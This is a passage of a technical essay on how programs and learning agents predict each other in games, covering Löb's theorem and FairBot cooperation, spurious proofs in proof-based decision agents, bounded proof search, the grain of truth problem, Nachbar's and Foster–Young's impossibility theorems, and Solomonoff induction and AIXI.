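A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A program can therefore check a proof line by line. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Programs and proofs have Gödel numbers, so PA can prove statements about what programs do and about what PA can prove. Logicians write □X for "X is provable".

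In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if PA proves "if X is provable, then X", then PA also proves X. This is surprising because anyone who accepts PA's axioms also accepts that whatever PA proves is true, yet PA can prove "if X is provable, then X" only when it can prove X anyway.

Let X be 2 + 2 = 5. Since this is false, "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5" amounts to "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable". If PA could prove that, it could also prove 2 + 2 = 5. So PA cannot prove its own consistency (that it is free of contradictions) unless it is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and the discussion under *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* derives it the same way.

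Löb's theorem can also help us build programs that cooperate. If a proof in PA that the programs cooperate would make them cooperate, and PA can prove this about them, then such a proof exists.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it:

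```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if provable("opponent(fairbot) == 'cooperate'"):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

Suppose two programmers each write their own version of FairBot. Let A be the statement that the first version cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. From the text of the two programs, PA proves "if B is provable, then A" and "if A is provable, then B".
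2. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. PA therefore proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds that the other's cooperation is provable, so both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of the question, around 95% guessed the opposite, that the search would fail and both programs would defect. A proof that one FairBot cooperates seems to need a proof that the other does, which needs a proof about the first, and so on forever.

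The proof of Löb's theorem avoids this nesting with a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "If this sentence is provable, both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose S is provable. Then PA can also prove that S is provable, and by combining the two it can prove that both programs cooperate.
2. If their cooperation is provable, they do cooperate, because of how they are written.
3. So if S is provable, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what S states, so we have proved S.
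4. Since S is provable, both programs cooperate.

Two copiers could consistently both cooperate or both defect, but when programs search for proofs, the outcome depends on which statement they try to prove. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Although it looks more generous than FairBot, it defects against its own copy, by the same argument with "defect" in place of "cooperate". The programmer's choice of statement therefore determines the outcome, much as the line that ends the simulation does in `grounded`.

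### PrudentBot and the stronger proof system

FairBot never cooperates with a defector, as long as everything PA proves is true. It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 2 when defecting would earn 3. Oesterheld doubted that this was a mistake when `grounded` did it, but Barasz and colleagues consider it a fault. They imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect friends. The virus could have mutated to make its host much sicker, but it did not. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma against an unconditional cooperator, yet nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it.

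Their PrudentBot adds a test of how the opponent treats `defectbot`, a program that always defects:

```
def prudentbot(opponent):
    if (provable("opponent(prudentbot) == 'cooperate'")
        and provable_plus("opponent(defectbot) == 'defect'")):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

`provable_plus` uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. To see why PrudentBot needs this axiom, suppose its opponent is FairBot. The second test then requires a proof that FairBot defects against `defectbot`, which FairBot does only if PA has no proof that `defectbot` cooperates. Such a proof would contradict the text of `defectbot`, so proving that none exists amounts to proving that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove this, but PA+1 can. If both tests used PA, PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

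Here are the row program's payoffs when unconditional programs, FairBot and PrudentBot play one another:

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three against each of these opponents. No program can do best against every opponent, because for any program someone could write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with `defectbot`. They doubt anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they found no good definition of "optimal" that excludes such cases.

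### Calculating the moves without searching for proofs

We can write FairBot's rule as "FairBot cooperates with X if and only if □(X cooperates with FairBot)". Barasz and colleagues proved that when both players' rules mention the opponent's move only inside a □, the two formulas together have exactly one solution, and nothing else in the players' code affects their moves. Two FairBots give the formulas "A if and only if □B" and "B if and only if □A", which have one solution, whereas two copiers give the same formulas without the □, which have two.

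We can find the programs' moves using Kripke semantics. We calculate the moves at level 0, then level 1, and so on, counting □X ("X is provable") as true at a level if X is true at every lower level. There are no levels below 0, so everything counts as provable there. The moves eventually stop changing, and these final moves are the ones the programs make.

| Pair | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
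|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| FairBot and `defectbot` | FairBot cooperates, `defectbot` defects | Both defect | Both defect |
| Two programs that cooperate unless they prove defection | Both defect | Both defect | Both defect |
| FairBot and a program that cooperates unless it proves defection | FairBot cooperates, the other defects | FairBot defects, the other cooperates | FairBot defects, the other cooperates |

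In the last row, neither program finds a proof, so each makes its fallback move and FairBot gets 3. Two of the researchers wrote software to do these calculations and used it to check their results. So an ordinary computer can work out what two players with unlimited proof search would do, although it could not run either of them.

### What unlimited search requires

Against `defectbot`, a FairBot that searched through all possible proofs would never stop, because there are infinitely many candidates and none proves cooperation. To defect, it needs the information that the search would fail, which a halting oracle can supply. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues state that their players consult an oracle about what is provable. They describe the unlimited computing power as mainly a conceptual simplification.

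A halting oracle did not help two players who both had one, because it could not determine whether programs that used it would halt. FairBot avoids this problem by using its oracle to check whether a search for a certain proof about its opponent ever ends. That search is an ordinary program even when the opponent has an oracle, so FairBot does not need a hierarchy of stronger oracles.

The drawback is that some facts about the opponent have no proof. Consider a program that cooperates if and only if PA does not prove that the program will cooperate. If PA proved that it will cooperate, the program would defect, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only truths, there is no such proof, and the program cooperates. Diagonalisation forces an error from a predictor that has to give an answer, but a player that looks for proofs can correctly find that none exists.

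### Agents that prove things about their own actions

FairBot follows a fixed rule for one game. The agent that took one box in Newcomb's problem is more general, since it chooses by proving what each option would lead to. On LessWrong, Slepnev and others tried to turn updateless decision theory into a program of this kind and found that valid proofs could lead it to a bad choice.

Benson-Tilsen (2014) explains the problem in *UDT with Known Search Order* using the example of an agent that can take $5 or $10. For each action, the agent looks for a proof of the form "if I take this action, I get this much" and uses the first one it finds.

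1. Suppose it is provable that the agent takes the $5.
2. Then it is also provable that it does not take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so PA can prove "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0".
3. If the agent comes across this proof before the correct one, it compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.
4. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if it is provable that the agent takes the $5, then it takes the $5". By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the agent takes the $5, and so it does.

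The proof about the $10 is called spurious, although it contains no mistake. Its conclusion is true only because the agent acts on it. The argument also requires that PA can prove the order of the agent's search, for example that the agent looks for a payoff of $0 before a payoff of $10.

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, proposed a remedy that became known as "playing chicken with the universe". Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, used it in the following agent:

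1. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that PA proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

If PA proves only truths, the rule in step 1 never applies, because the agent would make the proof false by acting on it. This blocks spurious proofs. In Newcomb's problem, for example, PA proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000. If PA also proved that taking one box yields $42, it could then prove that the agent does not take one box, and step 1 would make the agent take one box. So no such proof exists, and the agent takes one box to get the $1,000,000.

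Slepnev's agent needs the oracle to confirm that step 1 finds nothing. Slepnev did not want to limit the length of proofs instead, because any limit would be arbitrary. An unlimited search without step 1 could stop at a spurious proof.

Benson-Tilsen proved that, for a simple class of these agents, the only search order that guarantees the best action is equivalent to playing chicken. For each action, the agent must first look for a proof of the highest conceivable payoff. He still found the remedy unsatisfying because the agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do. The agent might also delete the rule if it could rewrite itself, and the rule has no simple equivalent for agents that reason with probabilities.

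*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows that spurious proofs can also come from outside the agent. It describes an agent that accepts proofs from a separate program and acts on any that are valid. The program looks only for a proof that taking the $5 is best. If it finds one, the agent takes the $5, which makes the relevant statement true. Löb's theorem then guarantees that the program finds such a proof. This could also happen by accident. If working out the $10 payoff takes a long calculation, the genuine proof is long, but the spurious proof can be short because it skips the calculation.

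A provable consequence can be misleading even if it would pass other checks. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* considers an agent with two actions. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 yields 5. The agent chooses action 1 only if PA proves that this action yields 10. But if the agent chose action 1, PA would have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that action 1 would yield 0, although we have every reason to think that it would yield 10.

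Slepnev's agent easily handles the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, because PA proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. According to the discussion under his 2011 post, players with different programs were moderately difficult to handle, and the contributors had no approach to games with unequal payoffs and no good account of "agent simulates predictor".

### Cooperation with a finite search

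Some readers objected to this work's use of halting oracles and doubted that all of the results would hold for real computers, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the workshop where Barasz and colleagues developed their results. Critch (2016) answered with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, later published in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019).

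Give each FairBot a limit of k characters, so that it checks every text up to that length and defects if none is the proof it wants. It then always halts without an oracle. Let p[k] be the statement that two such FairBots cooperate. Critch's theorem applies to this and many other statements about a number k:

- Suppose the proof system can prove, for every k above some threshold, "if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p[k] is true".
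- Suppose also that f(k) is an increasing computable function and eventually stays above some fixed multiple of the logarithm of k.
- Then the system proves p[k] for every k above some possibly higher threshold.

For two FairBots, f(k) is k, which grows much faster than its logarithm. The logarithm matters because a proof about programs with limit k has to include k, and the number of digits in k grows like its logarithm. A limit of a trillion characters takes only 13 digits to write, so the limit leaves plenty of room for the proof.

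In a comment on *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch wrote that earlier theorems about short proofs didn't quite apply, because these programs refer to the lengths of proofs about themselves. The proof system must therefore be able to represent numbers, computable functions, proofs and the lengths of proofs. Critch and colleagues also assume that the time it takes to expand and check a proof is proportional to its length.

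The result extends to programs that randomise. If each program cooperates with probability q after proving that the other cooperates with probability at least q, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. At q = 0.9, the probability that both cooperate is at least 80%, or 81% if their random draws are independent.

A bounded FairBot also cooperates with any opponent that reliably rewards cooperation when it is easy to verify. It defects against a program so convoluted that no proof of its cooperation fits within the limit, even if that program would have cooperated. Programmers who expect their code to face FairBots therefore have a reason to make it easy to analyse.

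### Proof length and choice of axioms

The limit on proof length has to be large enough. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect, playing against `defectbot`. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates and gets 0, because even the simple proof that `defectbot` defects doesn't fit. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. Two FairBots with very low limits would defect against each other for the same reason.

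A high limit creates a practical problem, because the number of texts to check grows exponentially with their length. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters in an alphabet of 50. Oesterheld therefore argued that simulation takes less computation. Critch and colleagues replied that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs checked the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. But the programmers would have to anticipate the proof, and its details depend on how both programs are written. Building FairBots that find the proof by themselves on an ordinary computer was still an open problem in 2022, although Critch and colleagues expected this to be possible.

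Critch and colleagues were also unsure how far the bounded results extend. LaVictoire and colleagues had stated that all of their theorems would hold for bounded programs with the right settings, but Critch and colleagues treated the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open question. They also could not prove what happens when a bounded FairBot meets a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. They conjectured that FairBot defects and the other program cooperates, as in the unlimited case in the table of levels.

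According to Barasz and colleagues, two FairBots can cooperate even if their proof systems contradict each other, as long as both systems include a shared one that is strong enough for Löb's argument. For example, one FairBot could use PA+1, and the other could use PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. However, the false axiom would leave the second FairBot open to exploitation. If its opponent were a program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, the program would defect, but the FairBot would prove from its false axiom that the program cooperates. The FairBot would therefore cooperate and get 0.

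*Comparing Payor & Löb* argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile, because small differences in the strength of the players' proof systems can determine whether they cooperate. For example, PrudentBot stops cooperating with copies of itself if we replace PA+1 with PA. The post also argues that the method does not carry over well to uncertain beliefs. I can be confident that my belief about X is accurate without thinking X is likely, so that confidence gives me no reason to believe X.

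The post suggests building on a related result, Payor's lemma, instead. It concerns statements X for which PA proves "if □(□X → X), then X", where the arrow means "if … then". Here X could be "everyone cooperates". Each player would then cooperate if it knew that a shared belief in cooperation would lead everyone to cooperate. The proof is short and needs no sentence that refers to itself:

1. If X is true, then □X → X is true as well. PA can prove this, so it proves "if □X, then □(□X → X)".
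2. By the assumption about X, □(□X → X) implies X. So PA proves □X → X.
3. Since □X → X is provable, PA proves □(□X → X).
4. By the assumption again, PA proves X.

The post finds this more promising for players that reason with probabilities, but it does not give a general decision procedure for them.

### Matching pennies

FairBots succeed because a proof of cooperation makes both programs cooperate. In matching pennies, a proof of either player's move would instead lead to a contradiction. Suppose each player plays the winning reply to any move it can prove the other will make. If PA proved that the matcher shows heads, it would also prove that the opponent replies with tails, and therefore that the matcher shows tails. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove which move either player makes.

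The programs still halt if they have an oracle or a length limit, but each makes its fallback move. Suppose the matcher shows heads if it proves that the mismatcher will, and the mismatcher shows heads if it proves that the matcher will show tails. Both otherwise show tails. Neither finds a proof, so both show tails and the matcher wins. If we rewrite the mismatcher to show tails when it proves that the matcher will show heads, and heads otherwise, it wins instead. As with Rubinstein's default actions, the winner depends on the choice of fallback move, which is unrelated to prediction.

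*Decision Theories*, a LessWrong post from 2012, warns that two programs trying to deduce each other's output may face this contradiction. It considers a program that plays a Nash equilibrium strategy whenever its deductions fail. In matching pennies, the program would get this strategy from the payoff table, not from a proof about its opponent.

In games with several good outcomes, the players also have to look for a proof of the same outcome. If both want to match, for example, they could look for a proof that both show heads or a proof that both show tails, and Löb's theorem would support either. Barasz and colleagues found that programs modelled on FairBot and PrudentBot turn such games into coordination or bargaining problems, and that their method does not show how to solve them.

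## Learning to predict a player who is also learning

Programs that simulate each other or search for proofs about each other need to read each other's code. Players who can't do this can still try to learn each other's behaviour from past moves if they meet many times. Nothing loops forever, because neither player runs the other. But the problem is still circular, because each player learns from moves that depend on what the other has learned.

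### Beliefs about strategies

In a repeated game, a history is the list of all moves so far, and a strategy gives the probability of each move after every possible history. A Bayesian player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies its opponent might be using. The strategies with positive probability form the player's hypothesis class. After each round, the player multiplies each strategy's probability by the probability that strategy gave to the opponent's move, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

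*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) uses an example from matching pennies. The matcher thinks the mismatcher always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin every round, and gives each possibility a probability of 1/3. If the mismatcher shows heads in round 1, the probability of "always tails" drops to 0, "always heads" rises to 2/3, and the fair coin stays at 1/3. The matcher now predicts heads with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. After ten straight heads, the probability of "always heads" is 99.9%.

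The player's best response is the strategy for the whole game with the highest expected payoff under its prior. Payoffs one round later count δ times as much, where δ is below 1, and a player with a low δ is impatient. In the example, the matcher's best response is to copy the mismatcher's first move in every later round. If the mismatcher is in fact tossing a coin, no other move would do better.

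### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that Bayesian players learn to predict each other if their beliefs are compatible with the strategies they actually use. This condition holds if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning it gives positive probability, however small, to the other player's actual strategy. If both players also choose best responses to their beliefs, their play eventually resembles a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

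A tiny probability is enough because each wrong prediction lowers the player's confidence in the other hypotheses. Suppose the matcher gives a probability of 1/1000 to the mismatcher's actual strategy, which doesn't randomise. The matcher's prior then gives the whole sequence of moves it sees a probability of at least 1/1000. Each time the matcher gives the actual next move a probability of one half or less, the probability of the sequence at least halves. Ten such rounds would bring it down to 1/1024 or less, so there can be at most nine, however long the game lasts. If the mismatcher randomises, the matcher learns the probability of each move but can't predict which one will be drawn.

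Once both players predict correctly, each is playing a best response to what the other does, which is almost the definition of a Nash equilibrium. But a player may still be wrong about how its opponent would respond to moves that nobody makes. Nachbar says that Kalai and Lehrer solved this by constructing an equilibrium with nearly the same course of play, in which the players would respond to those moves as their opponents expect.

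### Why a grain of truth is hard to have

In the example with three hypotheses, the matcher's best response is to copy the mismatcher's first move. If the mismatcher has the same three hypotheses about the matcher, its best response is to show the opposite of the matcher's first move from then on. Neither strategy is among the other player's three hypotheses.

Suppose both open with heads. From round 2 on, the matcher shows heads and the mismatcher shows tails, so the matcher loses every one of those rounds. The matcher has seen heads once and then only tails, which rules out both constant strategies, so it concludes that the mismatcher is tossing a coin. Heads and tails do equally well against a coin toss, so the matcher has no reason to change.

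Two matchers who each believe that the other is tossing a coin can do even worse. If they open with different sides, each copies the other's first move, and they fail to match in every round.

We could try to repair this by adding the missing strategies:

1. Add the mismatcher's best response, which settles on one side from round 2, to the matcher's class.
2. The matcher can no longer rely on round 1. A best response is now to watch round 2 as well and copy that move from round 3 on. Add this strategy to the mismatcher's class.
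3. The mismatcher can now best respond by watching round 3 and showing the opposite of that move from round 4 on. The matcher's class doesn't contain this strategy, so we have to return to step 1.

Each addition makes a player wait longer before it settles. If we add every strategy that settles by some fixed round, a best response never settles, because the opponent might always settle later. The best response is again outside the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes this as typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it learns about, as AIXI is.

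Putting all strategies in the class doesn't work either. There are too many for a prior to give each one a positive probability, and Nachbar points out that no forecasting method can predict every opponent. The argument is diagonalisation again, applied to a forecast instead of a simulation. For any method, there is an opponent that shows heads whenever the forecast gives heads a probability of at most one half, and tails otherwise, so the forecast is wrong by at least one half in every round.

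This difficulty is known as the grain of truth problem. Solving it takes a fairly broad class of strategies such that, when players' priors cover the whole class, their best responses belong to it too. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) note that any Nash equilibrium solves it trivially if each player's class contains only the other's equilibrium strategy. Such players have nothing to learn, because each starts out certain of the other's strategy.

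### A class that contains its own best responses

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma that does work. The strategy g₅ cooperates for five rounds and then defects forever, but switches to permanent defection earlier if the opponent defects. There is one such strategy for every number of rounds, including g₀, which always defects, and g∞, which defects only after the opponent has. These are called grim-trigger strategies, and each player is certain that the other uses one of them.

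Any best response to such a belief is also a grim-trigger strategy. Once either player has defected, the other will defect forever, so the best reply is to do the same. Before that, both players have cooperated in every round, so a player only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first.

That decision depends on the prior. Waiting one more round instead of defecting now lowers the player's payoff this round by 1 whatever the opponent does, because the player gets 2 instead of 3 or 0 instead of 1. If the opponent is still cooperating in the next round, waiting raises the player's payoff in that round by 2, from 1 to 3. Waiting is therefore better if 2δ times the probability of that continued cooperation is more than 1. At δ = 0.9, the probability has to be above about 56%.

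Suppose Alice gives g∞ an 80% probability and divides the rest among all the other strategies. She always prefers to wait, so she plays g∞. Bob gives g₁₀ a 90% probability and g∞ 10%. He plans to defect in round 10, just before he expects Alice to, so he plays g₉. Each prior contains a grain of truth. After round 10 both players defect forever, and both predict this correctly.

Bob still wrongly thinks Alice would probably have defected in round 11 anyway. He never finds out, because his own defection made her defect in that round. If he had started with Alice's prior, both would have cooperated forever.

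Leike and colleagues point out that the example fails if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. Suppose Alice thinks Bob plays g₅ with probability 80% and tit for tat with probability 20%, again with δ = 0.9. Her best plan is to cooperate for five rounds and defect in round 6, when g₅ would defect too. If Bob cooperates in round 6, he must be playing tit for tat, so she returns to cooperation. No grim-trigger strategy returns to cooperation after defecting, and tit for tat never defects first, so her best response is outside the enlarged class.

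### Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar asked whether careful players could meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition without starting in equilibrium. Suppose we choose a set of strategies for each player, which the opponent regards as possible. He proved that in many games three requirements conflict:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Prediction | If both players use strategies from their sets, each learns to predict the other. |
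| Optimisation | Each player's own set contains a best response to its beliefs. |
| Neutrality | The choice of sets does not assume an equilibrium in advance. |

Neutrality has five parts:

- The sets do not depend on the payoffs.
- The same criteria apply to both players, and the names of the moves make no difference.
- If a set contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variants, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
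- Giving a player additional moves does not remove strategies from its set.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic one that only makes moves the randomising strategy might make.

These conditions allow most sets defined by a limit on how complicated a strategy can be, such as all strategies that remember only the last ten rounds, or all that a program can carry out. The theorem applies to sufficiently impatient players in any game where neither player has a move that is always at least as good as every other. In some games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, it holds however patient the players are.

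The proof for matching pennies is similar to the argument about the `mismatcher` program:

1. Take any deterministic strategy s in the matcher's set. By neutrality, the mismatcher's set contains a strategy that works out what s does after each history and shows the other side. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, calls this the "evil twin" of s.
2. By the prediction requirement, a matcher that played s against the evil twin would learn to predict it.
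3. The matcher would then expect to lose every round if it continued with s, although tossing a coin would win half the time. So s is not a best response to the matcher's beliefs.
4. If a randomising strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy made up of moves it might make. By neutrality, the set contains one of these, but step 3 showed that no deterministic strategy in the set is a best response. The set therefore contains no best response at all.

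The matcher only has to consider the evil twin possible and be able to learn to recognise it, even if the mismatcher never plays it. As Nachbar (1997) put it, each player chooses a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not play.

An equilibrium avoids the conflict only by violating neutrality. If each player is certain that the other tosses a coin every round, tossing a coin is a best response and both predictions are right. But if the matcher's three-strategy prior gives "always heads" and "always tails" any positive probability, coin tossing is no longer a best response, because the matcher could do better by watching for a constant strategy and exploiting it.

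The grim-trigger example doesn't contradict the theorem, because defection is always the better move in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The class also isn't neutral, because swapping the names of the moves would produce strategies that defect at first and cooperate later, and the class contains none of these.

In 2003 Nachbar replaced neutrality with a weaker condition and showed that the conflict remains even if players can randomise and accept strategies slightly worse than a best response. The allowed loss must be small from every point that the player thinks the game might reach.

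### Foster and Young's theorem

Nachbar's theorem shows only that learning can fail. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) describes games in which learning almost always fails, whatever the players believe at the start and however they learn from each other's moves.

Their example is matching pennies played for prizes such as an ice cream or a bag of chips, where each player knows how much it values the prizes but not how much the other player does. In the formal version, a small random amount from a continuous range changes each payoff before the game begins, and these amounts stay fixed in every round. Both players know how the amounts were drawn, but each sees only its own payoffs.

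We assume for now that the players care only about the current round. If both predict well, both have to randomise, because a definite move by either player leads to a contradiction, as it does with two programs that predict each other.

A rational player randomises only if its moves have exactly equal expected payoffs. Suppose the matcher gets 1.01 for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and 0 otherwise. It is indifferent only if it predicts that its opponent will show heads with probability 1/2.01, or about 0.4975. If it predicts heads with probability 0.498, it shows heads for certain.

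The matcher's prediction can depend only on its initial beliefs and on past moves. Before round 11 there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, so the matcher can make at most about a million different predictions for that round. With the other payoffs fixed, each prediction makes the matcher indifferent between heads and tails for only one value of its payoff for matching on heads. If that payoff is drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that it equals any of those values is zero, even counting every round of an infinite game. So neither player ever randomises, and in every round at least one of them predicts badly.

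James Jordan had used a similar argument in 1993 to show that players who ignore the future can't learn equilibria that require randomising. Foster and Young extended it to players who value future rounds. This case is harder because patient players might respond to each other in predictable ways without randomising, and because equal expected payoffs no longer correspond to a simple equation.

Their proof first shows that if both players predict well, neither can expect to do much better than break even. If one player almost never showed heads in some round, the other could exploit this, toss a coin from then on, and expect to earn more than the break-even payoff. So both players have to randomise for many rounds in a row. Each must then expect the same payoff from showing heads in all those rounds as from showing tails in all of them, assuming optimal play afterwards. With enough rounds,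 this is possible for at most one value of a certain combination of payoffs, and a random draw again has probability zero of producing that value.

The full theorem covers finite two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and, at every equilibrium, both players play each of their moves with positive probability. If the random changes to the payoffs are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never stays close to a Nash equilibrium. Occasional bad predictions don't count as failure if the average squared error shrinks to zero.

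Suppose each player in matching pennies thinks the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and considers every value equally likely at first. This is a form of fictitious play, in which players respond to how often their opponent has made each move. After seeing 6 heads in 10 rounds, the player who wins by matching predicts heads with probability 7/12 and so shows heads with certainty. Over time heads and tails appear about equally often, and each player predicts heads with a probability near one half. Someone watching the game might not see that neither player ever chooses at random. Nachbar remarks that it is as if each player were certain of being more sophisticated than its opponent.

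### What the theorems rule out

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem still holds, so in Foster and Young's games at least one player's prior almost always lacks a grain of truth. A player's strategy depends on its own payoffs, which are drawn from a continuous distribution, so each particular payoff table has probability zero. With only a thousand possible payoff tables, a prior could give positive probability to the strategy for each one.

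Whether the players in these games have failed depends on what they should be able to predict. Foster and Young compare a prediction with what the opponent is about to do given its private payoffs. A player that knows only how those payoffs were drawn might reasonably predict heads with probability one half for an opponent that is certain to show heads. Nachbar suggests that in such games it may be enough to learn how an opponent's strategy depends on its payoffs, without learning which payoffs it has, a standard by which learning can still succeed.

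Foster and Young's theorem also assumes that players learn only from observed moves, so it doesn't apply to players that can read each other's programs or payoffs. Those players face the difficulties of mutual simulation instead.

Players can also give up exact optimisation. In a later paper by Foster and Young, *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, each player holds a hypothesis about its opponent, tests it often against recent moves, and adopts a new one if it fails. The players' strategies are only nearly best responses, so they can randomise without being exactly indifferent. They also abandon Bayesian updating whenever they replace a hypothesis, so Nachbar's theorem does not apply to them.

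Norman (2022) showed in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that play converges to equilibrium if players can learn to predict optimal play, even if they cannot predict every other strategy they consider possible. He found that this weaker requirement is compatible with optimisation in many games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

Nachbar would rather keep prediction and optimisation and give up the diversity condition that replaced neutrality. He suggested that a careful player might use the payoffs to decide which strategies to take seriously, but he had no theory of how to do this. Leike and colleagues later found a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the relevant best responses. They used reflective oracles, which can answer at random when a definite answer would contradict itself.

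## Why AIXI cannot represent another AIXI

Bayesian players learn to predict each other if each one's hypothesis class contains the other's strategy. One way to try to ensure this is to include every strategy that a program can carry out. Ray Solomonoff developed a prediction method along these lines in the 1960s, and Marcus Hutter built AIXI on it in 2000. AIXI can learn to predict any computable opponent, but AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypothesis class does not contain another AIXI.

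### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol of a sequence, such as an opponent's next move, from all the programs that could have produced the sequence so far. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, gives this formula:

```
M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p with U(p) = x*
```

Here x is the sequence so far, U is a universal Turing machine, and ℓ(p) is the length of the program p in bits. U(p) = x* means that when U runs p, its output begins with x. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple explanations count most. M(x) is also the probability that U's output begins with x if we choose the bits of its program by tossing a coin.

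The probability that heads comes next is M(x followed by heads) divided by M(x). Suppose only three programs, of 10, 11 and 12 bits, fit an opponent's past moves. The first two print heads next and the third prints tails. Their weights are 1/1024, 1/2048 and 1/4096, so heads has a probability of 6/7.

Solomonoff induction's predictions converge to the true probabilities if the sequence comes from a computable source, even a random one. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states that they converge quickly. If a predictor that knew the source would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus an amount that grows like √E.

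### How AIXI chooses an action

Solomonoff induction only predicts, whereas AIXI also acts. In each round it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a numerical reward r. In round k it chooses its action as follows:

```
aₖ = arg max  Σ     …  max  Σ     [rₖ + … + rₘ]  Σ  2^(−ℓ(q))
          aₖ oₖrₖ       aₘ oₘrₘ                  q
```

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

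- Each q is a program that could be AIXI's environment. The last sum covers every q that would return the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ if AIXI took the actions a₁ … aₘ. As before, shorter programs weigh more.
- The bracket is the total reward from the current round k to the final round m.
- Each Σ over o and r averages over what the environment might return, and each "max" picks the best action at that point. They alternate because AIXI will know the earlier results when it chooses its later actions.
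- "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum.

In the last round of matching pennies, an AIXI that plays the matcher against the three programs above expects 6/7 from heads and 1/7 from tails, so it shows heads.

Checking every possible future takes an enormous but finite amount of time if the number of rounds is finite. The sum over programs is harder, because there are infinitely many programs and some run forever without producing more output. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that Solomonoff induction must not get stuck in an infinite loop when one of its hypotheses does, so it needs a halting oracle. AIXI therefore needs more than unlimited ordinary computing time.

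### The environments AIXI considers

We can approximate M(x) by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever the output of a program p begins with x. The estimate never falls and approaches M(x), but we never know how far below M(x) it still is. A quantity that a program can approximate from below in this way is called lower semicomputable. AIXI's hypothesis class consists of all environments whose probabilities are lower semicomputable and whose responses don't depend on future actions.

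Some of these environments can stop responding. For example, a program might toss a coin, print "heads" if it lands heads, and otherwise loop forever. Its probabilities for the next symbol add up to only one half.

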